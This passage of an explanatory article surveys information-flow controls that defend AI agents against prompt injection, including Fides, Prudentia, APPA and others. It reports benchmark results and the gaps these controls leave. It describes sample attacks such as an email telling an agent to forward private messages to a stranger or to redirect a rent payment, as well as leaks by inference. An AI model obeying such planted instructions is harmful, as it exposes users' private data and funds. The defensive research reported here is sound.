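If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may receive a summary of both.

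A Fides policy can require that an action with serious consequences depend only on trusted data, and that a message go only to people entitled to read its contents. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise emails about a project for a manager, and one email contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. Fides can block the forwarding because the instruction came from an untrusted email and the stranger is not entitled to read the messages.

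Unlike CaMeL, Fides lets the planning model read untrusted text when necessary, but the policy may then block consequential actions for the rest of the run.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against Fides with its policies enforced. But Costa and colleagues had labelled every type of data field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted. The tests therefore show that the policies work when the labels are right, but they don't measure how often a company would label its own data correctly.

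Fides made the agent much less useful. The agent completed 52.5% of banking tasks with Fides and 98.8% without protection. Many of the failures were by design, because the tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Using a stronger model, o1, reduced the loss in some areas, raising completion of travel tasks under Fides from 41% to 68%.

A more detailed policy could help with tasks such as the rent payment. Costa and colleagues describe a rule that requires a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but lets its text come from an untrusted one. A similar rule could accept the new rent from the notice but require the payment number and recipient to come from elsewhere. That would stop the attacker from redirecting the subscription, but the attacker could still state a false rent.

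*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons make information-flow control look worse than it is, because in practice agents without it often need a person's approval for consequential actions. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such action could complete 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without help, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 59.1% for Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planning model knows the labels and policies.

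Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but a user who overlooks an instruction planted in the email would endorse that too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch harmful actions, but Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

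Another approach is to let an agent recover after a rule blocks it. *APPA* (2026) lets the agent inspect untrusted data in an isolated branch of its work, so the main branch remains free to act. Agents completed 64.2–91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that these controls reduced usefulness less in systems with denser connections between agents.

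### What data-flow controls leave unsolved

Someone must still decide which sources information-flow control should trust and what each tool may do with their data. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. Labels are also hard to track through a language model, which mixes text from many sources. If every answer inherits the strictest label from anything the model has read, the agent may soon be unable to act, but looser tracking could miss a source that influenced the answer.

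Information can also leak through an agent's choices. If an agent contacts a service only when a private record contains a certain fact, somebody watching the service can infer that fact without seeing the record. Costa and colleagues don't prevent such leaks, because doing so would block most useful actions after an agent reads private data. They also leave out leaks through timing and the size of network messages. *MNC* (2026) similarly found that messages between agents could still reveal private information by inference when access controls withheld the facts themselves.

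Controlling where data goes also does not ensure that its content is correct. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make an agent send an empty summary to the right person. A stricter policy could reject summaries of untrusted text, but then the agent could not summarise ordinary email from outside the company.

Finally, these controls don't correct the agent's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that a model may invent facts or misunderstand a task even when nobody is attacking it. An agent could mistake another scheduled payment for the rent and change it, using only trusted data and a tool that the task requires.
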